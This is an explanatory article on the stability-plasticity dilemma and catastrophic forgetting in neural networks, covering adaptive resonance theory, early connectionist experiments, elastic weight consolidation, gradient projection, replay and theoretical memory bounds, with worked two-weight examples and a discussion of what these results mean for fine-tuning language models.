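# The stability-plasticity trade-off in lifelong learning, and how far it explains large language models

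## What the stability-plasticity dilemma is and where it came from

The stability-plasticity dilemma is a problem for any system, biological or artificial, that keeps learning. Such a system needs both plasticity, the ability to learn something new in a given amount of training, and stability, the ability to retain what it learned earlier. The two conflict wherever old and new knowledge share storage. Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical theories of the brain, named the dilemma in 1980. Researchers now use the term mostly in work on continual learning (or lifelong learning), which trains one system on a stream of data or tasks that changes over time.

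McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) demonstrated the problem with a small simulation in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They trained an artificial neural network on simple statements about plants and animals. Given the inputs "robin" and "can", the network had to switch on the outputs "grow", "move" and "fly". After 500 passes through the whole set, its internal features separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. The researchers then introduced the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly, and trained the network on penguins alone. It learned the new facts quickly, but began to respond as if all animals, and to a lesser extent all plants, had the abilities of a penguin. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since penguins in the simulation can do everything fish can, but its answers about other birds became much worse.

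### What training changes

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights hold everything the network has learned, and there is no separate list of facts anywhere. To train the network, a researcher presents an example, compares the output with the desired one, and computes the error E. Every weight w then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error:

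w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w

The term ∂E/∂w is the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when that weight changes slightly. The learning rate ε is a small constant, 0.1 in the penguin network. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the standard method for computing the gradients is backpropagation, which works from the output layer back towards the input. During the penguin drill, E measured only errors about penguins, so no part of the calculation protected the weights that the network's answers about robins depended on.

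In continual learning, a task is a body of data together with something to do with it, such as adding one to a digit, telling cats from dogs or answering medical questions. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. Large language models have billions of weights, and developers train them in stages. Pretraining sets the weights using a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower data, such as legal documents or examples of helpful answers. Continued training on another large corpus is usually called continual pretraining. The later stages normally adjust weights that already hold the results of earlier ones, and their data often contains little of the original text. In that respect, fine-tuning a language model repeats the penguin drill, though the model is many orders of magnitude larger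 and has seen far more varied data.

### Grossberg's question

Grossberg originally wanted to know how a brain can learn quickly and still keep what it has learned. His example in *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013) is that people can learn to recognise a new friend without fear of forgetting what their family looks like. This problem had nothing to do with language models, and it was not quite the same as the penguin network's problem.

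Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, stated the question more exactly. A recognition system must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, yet remain stable when events are irrelevant or repetitive. Noise and routine therefore endanger memory as much as new subjects do. The system receives patterns in an arbitrary order, with no list of tasks and no signal when the subject changes, and forms its own categories from them.

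This makes the dilemma a question of when to learn. The system has to determine whether each input belongs to a familiar category, which may then need a small correction, or requires a new one. Carpenter and Grossberg argued that a category learner cannot do this alone. It will either be too rigid to form categories for unfamiliar patterns or so unstable that it endlessly recodes the categories it already has. They therefore added a second subsystem that responds to novelty and interrupts the category learner.

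### How adaptive resonance theory works

The resulting design is adaptive resonance theory, or ART. It processes an input in the following steps.

1. The input produces a pattern of activity on a first layer of units, each of which stands for some feature or combination of features.
2. These units send signals through weighted connections to a second layer, where each unit stands for a category. The category units compete, and in the simplest version the one with the strongest input wins.
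3. The winner sends signals back down to the first layer. These carry the category's template, a learned expectation of which features a member should have.
4. The first layer compares the template with the input. Features that are present in the input and absent from the template lose their activity.
5. If enough of the input survives the comparison, the two layers keep exciting each other. This is the resonance in the theory's name, and it lasts long enough for the weights to change. If too little survives, the novelty subsystem sends out a burst of activity that resets the second layer. The winning category stays switched off, and the input, which is still present, activates another candidate.

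The search continues until it finds a template that fits or reaches an untrained unit, which then becomes a new category.

This works largely because activity passes up and down between the layers far faster than the weights can change, so a wrong guess ends before it can affect memory. A category's weights change only after that category has passed the test on the current input. Ordinary gradient training has no such test, so any example that produces an error changes the weights.

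Learning is also conservative once it starts. In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1993) specify that a category learns only the features that survived the comparison, not the whole input. If features are either on or off, a template can lose features but never regain them, so a template with 30 features can lose one at most 30 times, however many inputs arrive. Grossberg points to mathematical proofs that such learning leads to stable memories of arbitrary events in any order.

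A parameter called vigilance sets how much of the input must match the template. Suppose the two must agree on at least 0.8 of the features. Carpenter and Grossberg describe two patterns of three features each that agree on two of them. The match is 2/3, or 0.67, which is too low, so the patterns get separate categories. The feature on which they differ becomes part of what defines each category. If both patterns gain the same 28 features, they still disagree in one place, but the match rises to 30/31, or 0.97. They now share a category, and the differing feature drops out of the template as noise. So whether the system learns a difference or discards it depends on how large the difference is relative to the whole pattern. The 0.8 threshold is only illustrative, since the 1986 paper gives no number for this example, but any value between 0.67 and 0.97 would sort the patterns the same way.

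Vigilance can also change with experience. If the system puts two things into one category and a penalty follows, vigilance rises and the categories become finer. At a setting of 0.98, the system would separate even the long patterns. Low vigilance produces broad categories with abstract templates, while at very high vigilance the system memorises individual examples.

Each truly novel input takes up a new unit, so Carpenter and Grossberg wrote in 1993 that learning stays stable "until the network's memory capacity is fully utilized". In their earlier paper, they wrote that the model could store arbitrarily many categories, but this assumes it has enough unused units. *The Stability Plasticity Dilemma*, a set of lecture slides from Middlesex University, calls ART a partial solution because it keeps adding "neurons" and does not allow forgetting. People do forget, and the slides describe a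 harder version of the problem in which a system should keep and lose the same memories that people do.

Grossberg considers catastrophic forgetting a good property in spatial and motor learning. The brain has to know how far to move an arm, and the settings that worked for an infant's arm would be harmful in an adult. Human experiments suggest that this exception does not cover all motor learning. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people who learned a dynamic movement task lost the benefit of earlier learning under some conditions but seemed immune to such losses under others, which suggests that motor skills can consolidate too. Even so, stability is worth having only for knowledge that remains true or useful, because a system that never discards anything will keep its mistakes and outdated facts.

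### The dilemma reaches backpropagation networks

By the late 1980s many psychologists were modelling human memory with networks that learn by backpropagation, an approach called connectionism. Two papers then showed how badly these networks perform when they learn one subject after another. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the work of that decade and gives the figures for the best-known experiment, by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" sums. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later they were down to 1%, and by the fifteenth round to zero.

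People also forget old material when they learn new material that resembles it, so some forgetting by the network would not have been surprising. McCloskey and Cohen therefore repeated a human experiment from 1959, in which Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers' recall of the first list declined gradually, and they could still produce more than half of it when their learning of the second had levelled off. The network had an extra input to distinguish the two lists, but, as McClelland and colleagues point out, it lost virtually the whole first list before it got anything right on the second. That early loss was not a trade-off, since it came with no gain on the second list.

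The other paper, Ratcliff's *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990), tested backpropagation models on recognition memory, the ability to say whether an item was among those studied earlier. The models again rapidly lost well-learned information as they learned new information. Ratcliff also found that the models did not steadily improve at telling studied items from new ones as they learned, and sometimes got worse. French discusses a related failure under the name "catastrophic remembering". Researchers can train a network to reproduce its input and then use the quality of the copy as a test of familiarity. After enough patterns, though, the network may become able to copy anything, and every input then looks familiar. Such a network is hard to place on a scale between stability and plasticity, because it reproduces both old and new patterns well but can't be used to tell them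 apart.

French calls catastrophic forgetting a radical form of the stability-plasticity problem, and traces it to the single set of shared weights that also makes these networks good at generalising. This connection changed the question somewhat. Carpenter and Grossberg had asked when a system should learn. In the backpropagation experiments, the researcher decides that by choosing the data and starting the training, so the remaining question is how to add new learning without damaging earlier learning stored in the same weights.

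Most of the early remedies tried to reduce the overlap, so that different patterns would use different units. French's method slightly raised the activity of the most active units in the middle layer and lowered that of the others. This reduced forgetting significantly when there were not too many patterns to learn, but sparse coding of this kind tended to make networks worse at generalising to new examples. In another model, ALCOVE, the trade-off is adjustable. Each middle unit responds only to a limited region of possible inputs. Narrow regions protect old learning, but widening them to restore generalisation also brings back the interference.

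A second group of remedies mixed old examples into the new training, which psychologists called rehearsal and machine learning researchers usually call replay. It reduced forgetting in every variant French reviews, but it requires keeping the old data. In 1995 Robins avoided this requirement by feeding random inputs to the trained network and recording its outputs. These artificial pairs can replace the lost examples, though they work less well than real ones.

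*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes, among other remedies, Hetherington's procedure of first training a network on a large body of items of the same type as those it would later learn one after another. French reports that McRae and Hetherington showed in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappears after such pretraining if the domain has a good deal of internal structure. Once a network has captured the regularities of a domain, most new examples resemble old ones, and it can learn them with little disturbance. Because language has this kind of structure and a list of arbitrary word pairs does not, the forgetting in the addition and word-pair experiments is a poor guide to how much a heavily pretrained language model will forget.

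How much a network appears to have forgotten also depends on the test. The first studies counted an item as lost if any output unit was more than 0.5 away from its target. In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material, which was often very little time. Much of the knowledge had evidently survived in the weights even though the answers were wrong. Later work showed that in some cases more of the knowledge itself is lost, and researchers have since reported both measures.

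The relearning test works on animals too. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as though they had kept nothing from the first training. Other rats learned both intervals during the same period. Even after long training on 40 seconds alone, they could switch quickly to 8 and then back to 40. French considers catastrophic forgetting one reasonable interpretation of the first result. If he is right, brains can suffer from it too, and mixing the training protects them as it protects a network.

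### Two memories instead of one

McClelland and colleagues treated the failure of these networks as a clue to why mammals have two memory systems. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can't form new memories of events and lose memories from the period just before the injury, but keep older ones. Animal experiments show the same pattern. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while rats damaged after a longer delay did much better. Memories seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and become independent of it over time.

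On their account, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and then repeatedly reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each reinstatement changes the connections there slightly. The researchers used the penguin simulation to explain why the neocortex does not learn the new fact at once. They ran it a second time with the same facts and learning rate, but mixed the penguin in with all the other plants and animals. The network now learned about penguins much more slowly, but it never lost more than a little of its other knowledge. In modern terms this is close to joint training, in which a network sees the data for all tasks together. Researchers commonly use joint training as the reference for what a continual learner could achieve.

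The paper also argues against curing forgetting by storing every memory separately. When the researchers trained the network further on its old facts mixed with a single new one, that a sparrow is a bird, it gave suitable answers about what sparrows can do because its internal representation of the sparrow overlapped with those of the robin and the canary. Removing the overlap protects old facts from new ones, but it also prevents the network from applying old knowledge to new cases. Having two systems avoids this trade-off, because the fast one can keep its records separate while the slow one lets them overlap.

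The biological evidence was incomplete, and the paper presents its account as provisional. Recordings from rats showed that hippocampal cells that had fired together while the animal explored tended to fire together again during later sleep, but there was little direct evidence at the time that this activity reinstated patterns in the neocortex. The scheme was somewhat more successful as an engineering idea. In 1997 French, and independently Ans and Rousset, built pairs of networks, one for new material and one for long-term storage, which exchanged artificial patterns of the kind Robins had proposed. Both designs forgot gradually. However, French's review ends by cautioning that two systems may not be the only way to handle the problem.

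### From a dilemma to a trade-off

All these networks had too much plasticity. Others had too little, and ended up making fewer errors on the items they learned first, even when later items appeared just as often overall. This effect, called entrenchment, resembles one in people, who read and name words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned later. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) complained that researchers had been studying too much and too little plasticity as if they were separate subjects.

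One explanation is the way backpropagation calculates weight changes. Each unit in these older networks passes its input through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output y lies between 0 and 1. Backpropagation multiplies the unit's error by the slope of that curve, y(1 − y). The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, where the same error therefore produces a change roughly 25 times smaller. Early training pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, and after that even a completely wrong answer hardly changes the weights. In 1988 Fahlman proposed adding a small constant to the slope. A constant of 0.1 raises the two slopes to 0.35 and 0.11, which reduces the difference to a factor of about three.

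Mermillod and colleagues report that early items had an advantage in their simulations without Fahlman's constant, and that this advantage vanished when they set the constant to 0.1. They also found much less catastrophic forgetting of early items once the network had become entrenched. They conclude that forgetting and entrenchment are two ends of one continuum. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because the article is a short opinion piece that rests largely on the group's own simulations, and Ellis and Lambon Ralph had earlier found that early items kept their advantage even with the constant. Mermillod and colleagues suspect that the size of the training sets explains the disagreement. It is also uncertain whether this mechanism, which depends on the flat ends of the sigmoid, accounts for the loss of plasticity that later experiments found in deeper networks.

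The continuum describes well what happens when someone adjusts one setting in a given network, but it does not cover every remedy. In the second penguin run, the learning rate stayed the same and only the order of the data changed, yet nearly all the interference disappeared. However, the network learned more slowly and needed continued access to the old data. ART needs additional units instead. How much stability and plasticity a system can have at the same time is therefore not fixed, but improving both usually has some other drawback.

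The meaning of the term has shifted. Grossberg describes a dilemma that a brain, or a good design, must *solve*, and he holds that ART solves it. Mermillod and colleagues describe too much of one property or the other, which implies a balance. Research on continual learning has largely adopted this second usage. A trade-off curve makes it more exact by showing the best retention of old learning available at each level of new learning. Lowering the learning rate, for example, may only move a network to another point on its curve. Replay, extra units or a second memory can raise the curve itself, so a fair comparison between methods has to count the stored data, added weights and longer training that made the improvement possible.

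## How new training overwrites old knowledge, and what penalties and replay do about it

The penguin network damaged its knowledge of robins because every weight change followed the error on penguins alone. A short calculation gives the damage from one step. Write θ for the list of all the weights, L_old for the error on the old task, which machine learning researchers call the loss, and L_new for the loss on the new task. Each loss has a gradient, g_old or g_new, with one number per weight. Training on the new task replaces θ with θ − η g_new, where η is the learning rate (ε in the earlier formula). If the step is small, then

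L_old(θ − η g_new) ≈ L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A step on the new task also lowers the old loss when this sum is positive, but raises it when the sum is negative, because the gradients then oppose each other. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, also write out the remainder that the approximation omits, which is proportional to η². This remainder is tiny for one small step, but it turns out to matter.

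In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define transfer and interference by the sign of the dot product of two examples' gradients. The examples transfer to each other if it is positive and interfere if it is negative. Both effects require shared weights, since the product is zero for examples that depend on entirely different weights. Keeping old and new knowledge in separate weights therefore prevents both, as McClelland and colleagues had already argued with the sparrow example. Riemer and colleagues add that a network that protects old knowledge by sharing as few weights as possible also loses some of its ability to learn later tasks from earlier ones.

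### A model with two weights

The smallest useful example is a linear model with output w1·x1 + w2·x2. The old task has one training example, where the input (1, 0) should give 1, and the new task has another, where (1, 1) should give 0. With half the squared error as the loss, training on the old task from zero leaves the weights at (1, 0). The new input then produces 1 instead of 0, and the gradient is (1, 1), so both weights fall by equal amounts until they sum to zero at (½, −½). The output for the old input has dropped from 1 to ½, although the weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks.

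At (1, 0) the old loss is at its minimum, so the old gradient is zero and the first-order rule predicts no change in the old loss. But with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.9, −0.1), and the old answer falls to 0.9. All of the resulting increase in the old loss comes from the η² remainder. Only after this step is there an old gradient, (−0.1, 0), for the new gradient of (0.8, 0.8) to oppose. Any network that has fully learned its old task starts the new one in this position, so the dot product can show a conflict only after some harm has occurred. That initial harm depends on the curvature of the old loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the weights move away from the minimum.

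### How well the rule predicts forgetting in language models

Opposed gradients accompany forgetting in large models. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested language models on a set of questions, then trained them on the ones they got wrong. Some of the questions they had answered correctly had gradients that opposed those of the new material. Within this group, most of the forgetting occurred in the third with the strongest opposition. The strength of the opposition therefore indicates which knowledge is at risk, but not whether a particular fact will survive a particular training run.

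In September 2026, Su and Zhang tried to answer that harder question in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. For each fact they wanted to protect, they tracked a margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero. They nudged the parameters at several points in a reference run, reran the rest of the training, and recorded how far each margin moved. They used these measurements to build a first-order model of the response to training. On models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, its predictions for new nudges correlated with the actual results at 0.974 to 0.998.

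Five preregistered predictions of forgetting built on this accurate model nevertheless failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any on which the researchers had checked the first-order model. They therefore turned to an upper limit on the probability of forgetting:

probability ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

Here a is the distance between the fact's margin in the reference run and a boundary just above zero. R measures how much the responses change during the run. V estimates the variance from the random order of the training examples, and c is the largest effect a single step can have. The formula applies only if R is smaller than a.

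A simpler limit, with R set to zero, certified 81% of the eligible facts as having less than a 5% chance of being forgotten. It failed in 14 of 112 conditions, always on facts for which R was at least as large as a. The full limit, with R included, certified only 24% of the facts but held in every condition, and the models forgot none of those facts in 34,256 pairings of a fact with a test run. A first-order estimate can therefore bound forgetting when a fact's response to training stays steady compared with its margin.

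The condition is conservative, since most of the facts it excludes also survived. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern after seeing part of their data. Their confirmatory tests succeeded but included only three cases where the simpler limit failed. Their mathematical guarantee covers a linear stand-in for the language model. The runs lasted 40 or 80 steps of plain gradient descent, and under Adam, a more elaborate optimiser common in language-model training, the responses stopped being linear after about ten steps.

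### Trade-off curves and the causes of conflict

An obvious remedy for forgetting is to penalise any movement away from the old weights. In the two-weight model, this means minimising

L_new + (λ/2)[(w1 − 1)² + w2²]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum moves each weight down by 1/(2 + λ). The error on the old task is then 1/(2 + λ), and the error on the new task is λ/(2 + λ). With no penalty they are ½ and 0. At λ = 2 they are ¼ and ½, and at λ = 8 they are 0.1 and 0.8. Twice the old error plus the new error always equals 1, so every gain on one task costs something on the other. Stopping the training early produces exactly the same pairs of errors, because the two weights still fall together.

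These pairs form a trade-off curve, but the curve belongs to the plain penalty and not to the two tasks. The old input never used w2, so a penalty on w1 alone is enough:

L_new + (λ/2)(w1 − 1)²

For any positive λ, both terms are zero at (1, −1), where both tasks have zero error. Training on the old and new examples together reaches the same point. Tuning λ in the plain penalty only changes the position on its line, while penalising the right weight shifts the whole curve.

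Some tasks conflict in ways that no training method can resolve. Suppose the old task requires the output 1 for the input (1, 0) and the new task requires 0 for the same input. The output for that input is the weight w1, so the two errors add up to at least 1. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers kept the inputs the same and gradually changed the second task's targets from matching the first task's to being their opposites. When the targets were opposite, the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions and forgetting was greatest. A task halfway between the two extremes caused much less forgetting.

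The original example is this same conflict with a cue added. x1 is 1 in both tasks, and the required answer is 1 in one and 0 in the other, but x2 is on only in the new task, so the model can tell the tasks apart. McCloskey and Cohen's network had such a cue for its two word lists, so the material did not require it to forget the first list.

A trade-off can arise when tasks require different outputs for otherwise identical inputs. More memory or computing won't resolve this conflict unless something in the input distinguishes the tasks.

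Conflict between tasks can also come from too little capacity. Suppose the two-weight model has a third task, in which (0, 1) should give 1. No input has two different answers, but no pair of weights satisfies all three requirements. The best weights joint training can find are (⅓, ⅓), which leave an error of ⅔ on each example. The three tasks make up the "exclusive or" function, which a network with one hidden layer can represent, so here a bigger model would remove the conflict.

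In the original two-task example, forgetting happened because the old data was missing. The model could have solved both tasks with the weights (1, −1), but any weights with w1 + w2 = 0 solve the new task, so (1, −1) and (½, −½) fit the new data equally well.

Joint training helps separate these cases. If it succeeds where sequential training fails, the model can fit all the targets together, and the forgetting comes from the missing old data. If joint training fails too, one can try larger models, and failure at every size suggests that the targets conflict. In practice the causes mix, and joint training may also fail because of poor optimisation. Penalties, gradient projection and replay all address the missing old data, but they differ in what they keep in its place.

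### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a way to find out which weights to protect. They call it elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, because the penalty acts like a spring attached to each weight, stiffer for the weights that the old task depends on. The network minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

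where θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task and Fᵢ is its importance. The importances are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate one, a researcher takes the gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages over old examples. Near a minimum, this average matches the curvature of the old loss, which is the quantity the first-order rule leaves out.

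The formula has a justification in probability theory. The old task's data make some settings of the weights more probable than others, and the resulting probability distribution can serve as the starting belief for the new task. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrower where Fᵢ is large.

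In the two-weight model, F is (1, 0) for the old task, so EWC penalizes only changes to w1 and reaches the solution (1, −1). With λ = 1, its penalty equals the old loss. In a deep network, the penalty only approximates the old loss, using a quadratic fitted at one point.

Besides the current weights, EWC stores the old weights and an importance value for each. The penalties for several tasks can be added into one, so storage need not grow with the number of tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty preserved performance on the first task much better but prevented the network from learning the second properly, as in the two-weight model. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest growth in errors.

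The team also trained agents on ten Atari video games in turn, awarding up to one point per game, with a full point for human-level play. Agents without EWC never totalled more than one point. Agents with EWC learned several games but did not match ten separately trained networks. These agents also stored recent experience from each game for replay and had a few weights reserved for each game, so EWC was not solely responsible for their results.

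Reversing the order of the two-weight tasks exposes a weakness in the diagonal penalty. Weights of (0, 0) already solve the task in which the input (1, 1) should give 0. That task constrains only the sum of the weights, so its full Fisher matrix has ones in all four places. The diagonal version drops the two off-diagonal ones, which link the weights, and so penalizes changes to each weight separately and equally. Training on the other task then leaves an error of 1/(1 + λ) on the old task and λ/(1 + λ) on the new one. With the full matrix, the penalty would be (λ/2)(w1 + w2)² and the model would reach (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

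The full matrix for a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a smaller approximation for diffusion models, a kind of image generator. It keeps only the matrix's dominant direction, which still includes links between weights. In the two-weight case, that direction captures the whole matrix, but in other networks it may miss a lot.

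The importance estimates can also be wrong. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) traces one error to confident predictions. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient in the last layer is proportional to p − 1. At p = 0.99 the gradient is 50 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so its square, which EWC uses to measure importance, is 2,500 times smaller. As the network learns an example better, the example therefore contributes less to protecting the weights it relies on.

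Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem when they added noise to the weights of a trained game-playing agent. Noise concentrated on the weights that EWC rated less important did less harm than uniform noise, so the importance estimates were informative. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to those estimates, still lowered the agent's score. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are free to change.

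Penalizing changes to each weight according to its estimated importance works better than penalizing all changes equally, even when the estimates are imperfect. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) compared the two methods on a series of image-classification tasks and found the first significantly better. It tested only settings where the network is told which task it faces, because earlier work had found that EWC performs poorly otherwise.

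### Gradient projection

Another approach corrects the direction of each training step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the best-known version, GEM. It stores some examples from every old task. Before each step, it computes the new gradient g and the gradient g_k on the stored examples of each old task k. If no dot product g · g_k is negative, the step goes ahead. Otherwise GEM replaces g with the nearest gradient that opposes none of the old ones. With a single old task, the replacement is

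g − [(g · g_k) / (g_k · g_k)] g_k

which removes the part of the step that would raise the old loss and leaves the rest.

In the two-weight model, the old gradient is zero at (1, 0), so GEM leaves the first step unchanged, and the weights move to (0.9, −0.1). GEM then blocks any further fall in w1, so only w2 moves, and training ends at (0.9, −0.9). The new task is solved, and the old error is 0.1 instead of ½. A smaller learning rate would reduce the old error further. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also add a small constant that biases the steps towards lowering the old losses, which here would move w1 back towards 1.

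GEM assumes that the loss is nearly linear over a single step and that the stored examples represent the old tasks well. Unlike EWC, it recalculates the old tasks' gradients at the current weights, so it does not depend on a quadratic approximation fitted much earlier. This requires computing an extra gradient for every old task at every step.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 86% with GEM, 55% with EWC and 53% with plain training. The same network trained on all the tasks in shuffled order reached 83%. With five passes per task, accuracy fell to 43% with plain training but rose to 89% with both GEM and shuffled training.

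Orthogonal gradient descent applies a stricter rule. It removes the part of each update that lies along the stored gradients, even when that part would have helped the old tasks. It also has to store those gradients, each as long as the full list of weights. Protecting too many directions can leave too few for learning, as Singh and colleagues showed when they split the digits into five tasks and trained a small network on them in turn. At the end, orthogonal gradient descent still had 99.9% accuracy on the first task, against 67.4% for plain training, but it reached only 42.7% on the last task, against 91.0%. Averaged over all five tasks, it did worse than plain training, at 68% against 76%. These numbers are poor evidence for ranking the methods, because they come from one network and only two passes per task, and EWC scored far below plain training in the same experiment.

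### Replay

Replay uses stored examples more simply, by mixing them with new ones in each batch. The weights then follow the average of the old and new gradients. In the two-weight model, this minimises the sum of the two losses and reaches (1, −1) without calculating each weight's importance. Replay also measures the actual loss on the old task at the current weights, though only on the stored examples.

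*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach, Ranzato and colleagues, 2019) found that training directly on stored examples, known as replay, works even with a very small memory. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had earlier rejected this approach because they considered it obvious that the network would overfit the few stored examples at the expense of the rest of the old task. The 2019 study used four image benchmarks in which the network saw each new example once. On one benchmark, with a single stored example per class, replay beat methods without a memory, including EWC, by about 15 percentage points, and beat A-GEM, a form of GEM that needs less computation, by 1.7 points. With 13 examples per class, the two leads grew to about 28 and more than 5 points.

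Their explanation is that training on the new tasks limits overfitting. A network trained only on the old examples could memorise them, but training on related new data keeps its features general. A-GEM, by contrast, uses the memory only to block harmful changes, and it underfitted the old data. If this explanation is right, replay should work less well when the new data has little in common with the old.

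The choice of examples matters when the memory is this small. Reservoir sampling gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the memory. When Chaudhry and colleagues left room for only about one example per class, reservoir sampling often dropped some early classes altogether, and the network forgot them. Reserving places for each class worked better at that size, but reservoir sampling was the best method above about three examples per class.

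Replay doesn't always require stored data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a small language model with two million weights on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. The model generated its own replay examples, much as Robins had used a network's own outputs in 1995, and forgetting disappeared. This method works only to the extent that a model can produce good samples of what it knows, which is easier for three-digit arithmetic than for a broad body of knowledge. *Replay on Demand* (2026) makes the equivalent point about real data in language-model training, where loss on the replayed text measures the forgetting of an ability only to the extent that the text represents that ability.

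*Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that replaying from a large memory of old data nearly eliminates forgetting but weakens the signal from the new task and reduces plasticity. The proportion of old data in the mix therefore works like λ, setting the balance between retaining old tasks and learning new ones. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of learning, that even a network that replays all its old data can forget a task if the accumulated noise in later tasks outweighs that task's signal. Learning the tasks with the strongest signal first can help prevent this.

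### What a perfect learner would have to remember

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what it would take never to forget. For each task, they consider the set of all weight settings that pass a chosen test, such as an average error below a limit. After every new task, an optimal learner's weights must lie in all the sets so far. In the two-weight model, the old set is the line w1 = 1 and the new one is the line w1 + w2 = 0, so the optimal weights are where they cross, at (1, −1). Plain training starts the new task with only one point from the old line, (1, 0).

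Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner generally needs perfect memory. Perfect memory here means enough information to reconstruct every solution that is still possible, apart from differences that no future task could reveal. The result assumes that future tasks may be almost anything, so the learner cannot safely discard any option. They use it to explain why replay had beaten penalties in benchmarks. Stored examples approximate the set of solutions to the old tasks, whereas a penalty relies on an assumed shape for that set, which is usually wrong in a deep network.

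Perfect memory can take little storage when the problem has a simple structure. One stored example fully describes the line w1 = 1, as do the old weights together with F. For any linear model with squared error, a table with one entry for each pair of weights, plus one number per weight, summarises any number of tasks exactly, but deep networks have no such summary.

The paper's other theorem holds that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof covers solution sets with certain complicated shapes, and Knoblauch and colleagues argue that even a linear model with a limit on its errors is hard enough. That example is unconvincing because each limit on an error is a linear inequality, and if the learner has kept the inequalities, standard linear programming can find a point that satisfies them all in polynomial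 time. The difficulty must come from richer models or from having discarded the inequalities. Worst-case hardness is also a weak guide to practice, because gradient descent regularly solves problems classed as intractable in learning theory.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, prove that for some families of tasks, the memory a learner needs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, even though a single rule fits all of them. In a simplified version of their proof, each early task gives the learner a few points labeled 1. The final task then gives it a huge number of points labeled 0, all from the region of one earlier task. To tell these points from the ones labeled 1, the learner needs the details of that earlier task. Since it cannot predict which task that will be, it must store the details of all of them.

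Going through the sequence of tasks more than once greatly reduces the memory needed. With one pass, the memory requirement contains the factor k/ε, where k is the number of tasks and ε the permitted error. With c passes, that factor shrinks to (k/ε)^(2/c), ignoring some logarithmic terms. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, it falls from 10,000 to 10 after eight passes. Chen and colleagues consider this encouraging for replay. Their lower bound applies to families of tasks built to be difficult, so it does not imply that related tasks, such as reading different kinds of text, each need separate memory.

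### When similar tasks interfere

The theorems on memory don't establish how much an ordinary learner forgets if it stores nothing. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked this out for linear models under three main assumptions: some setting of the weights solves all the tasks, each task alone has more than one solution, and training on each task continues until the error is zero. Each round of training then moves the weights to the nearest solution of the current task, which is how the two-weight model went from (1, 0) to (½, −½).

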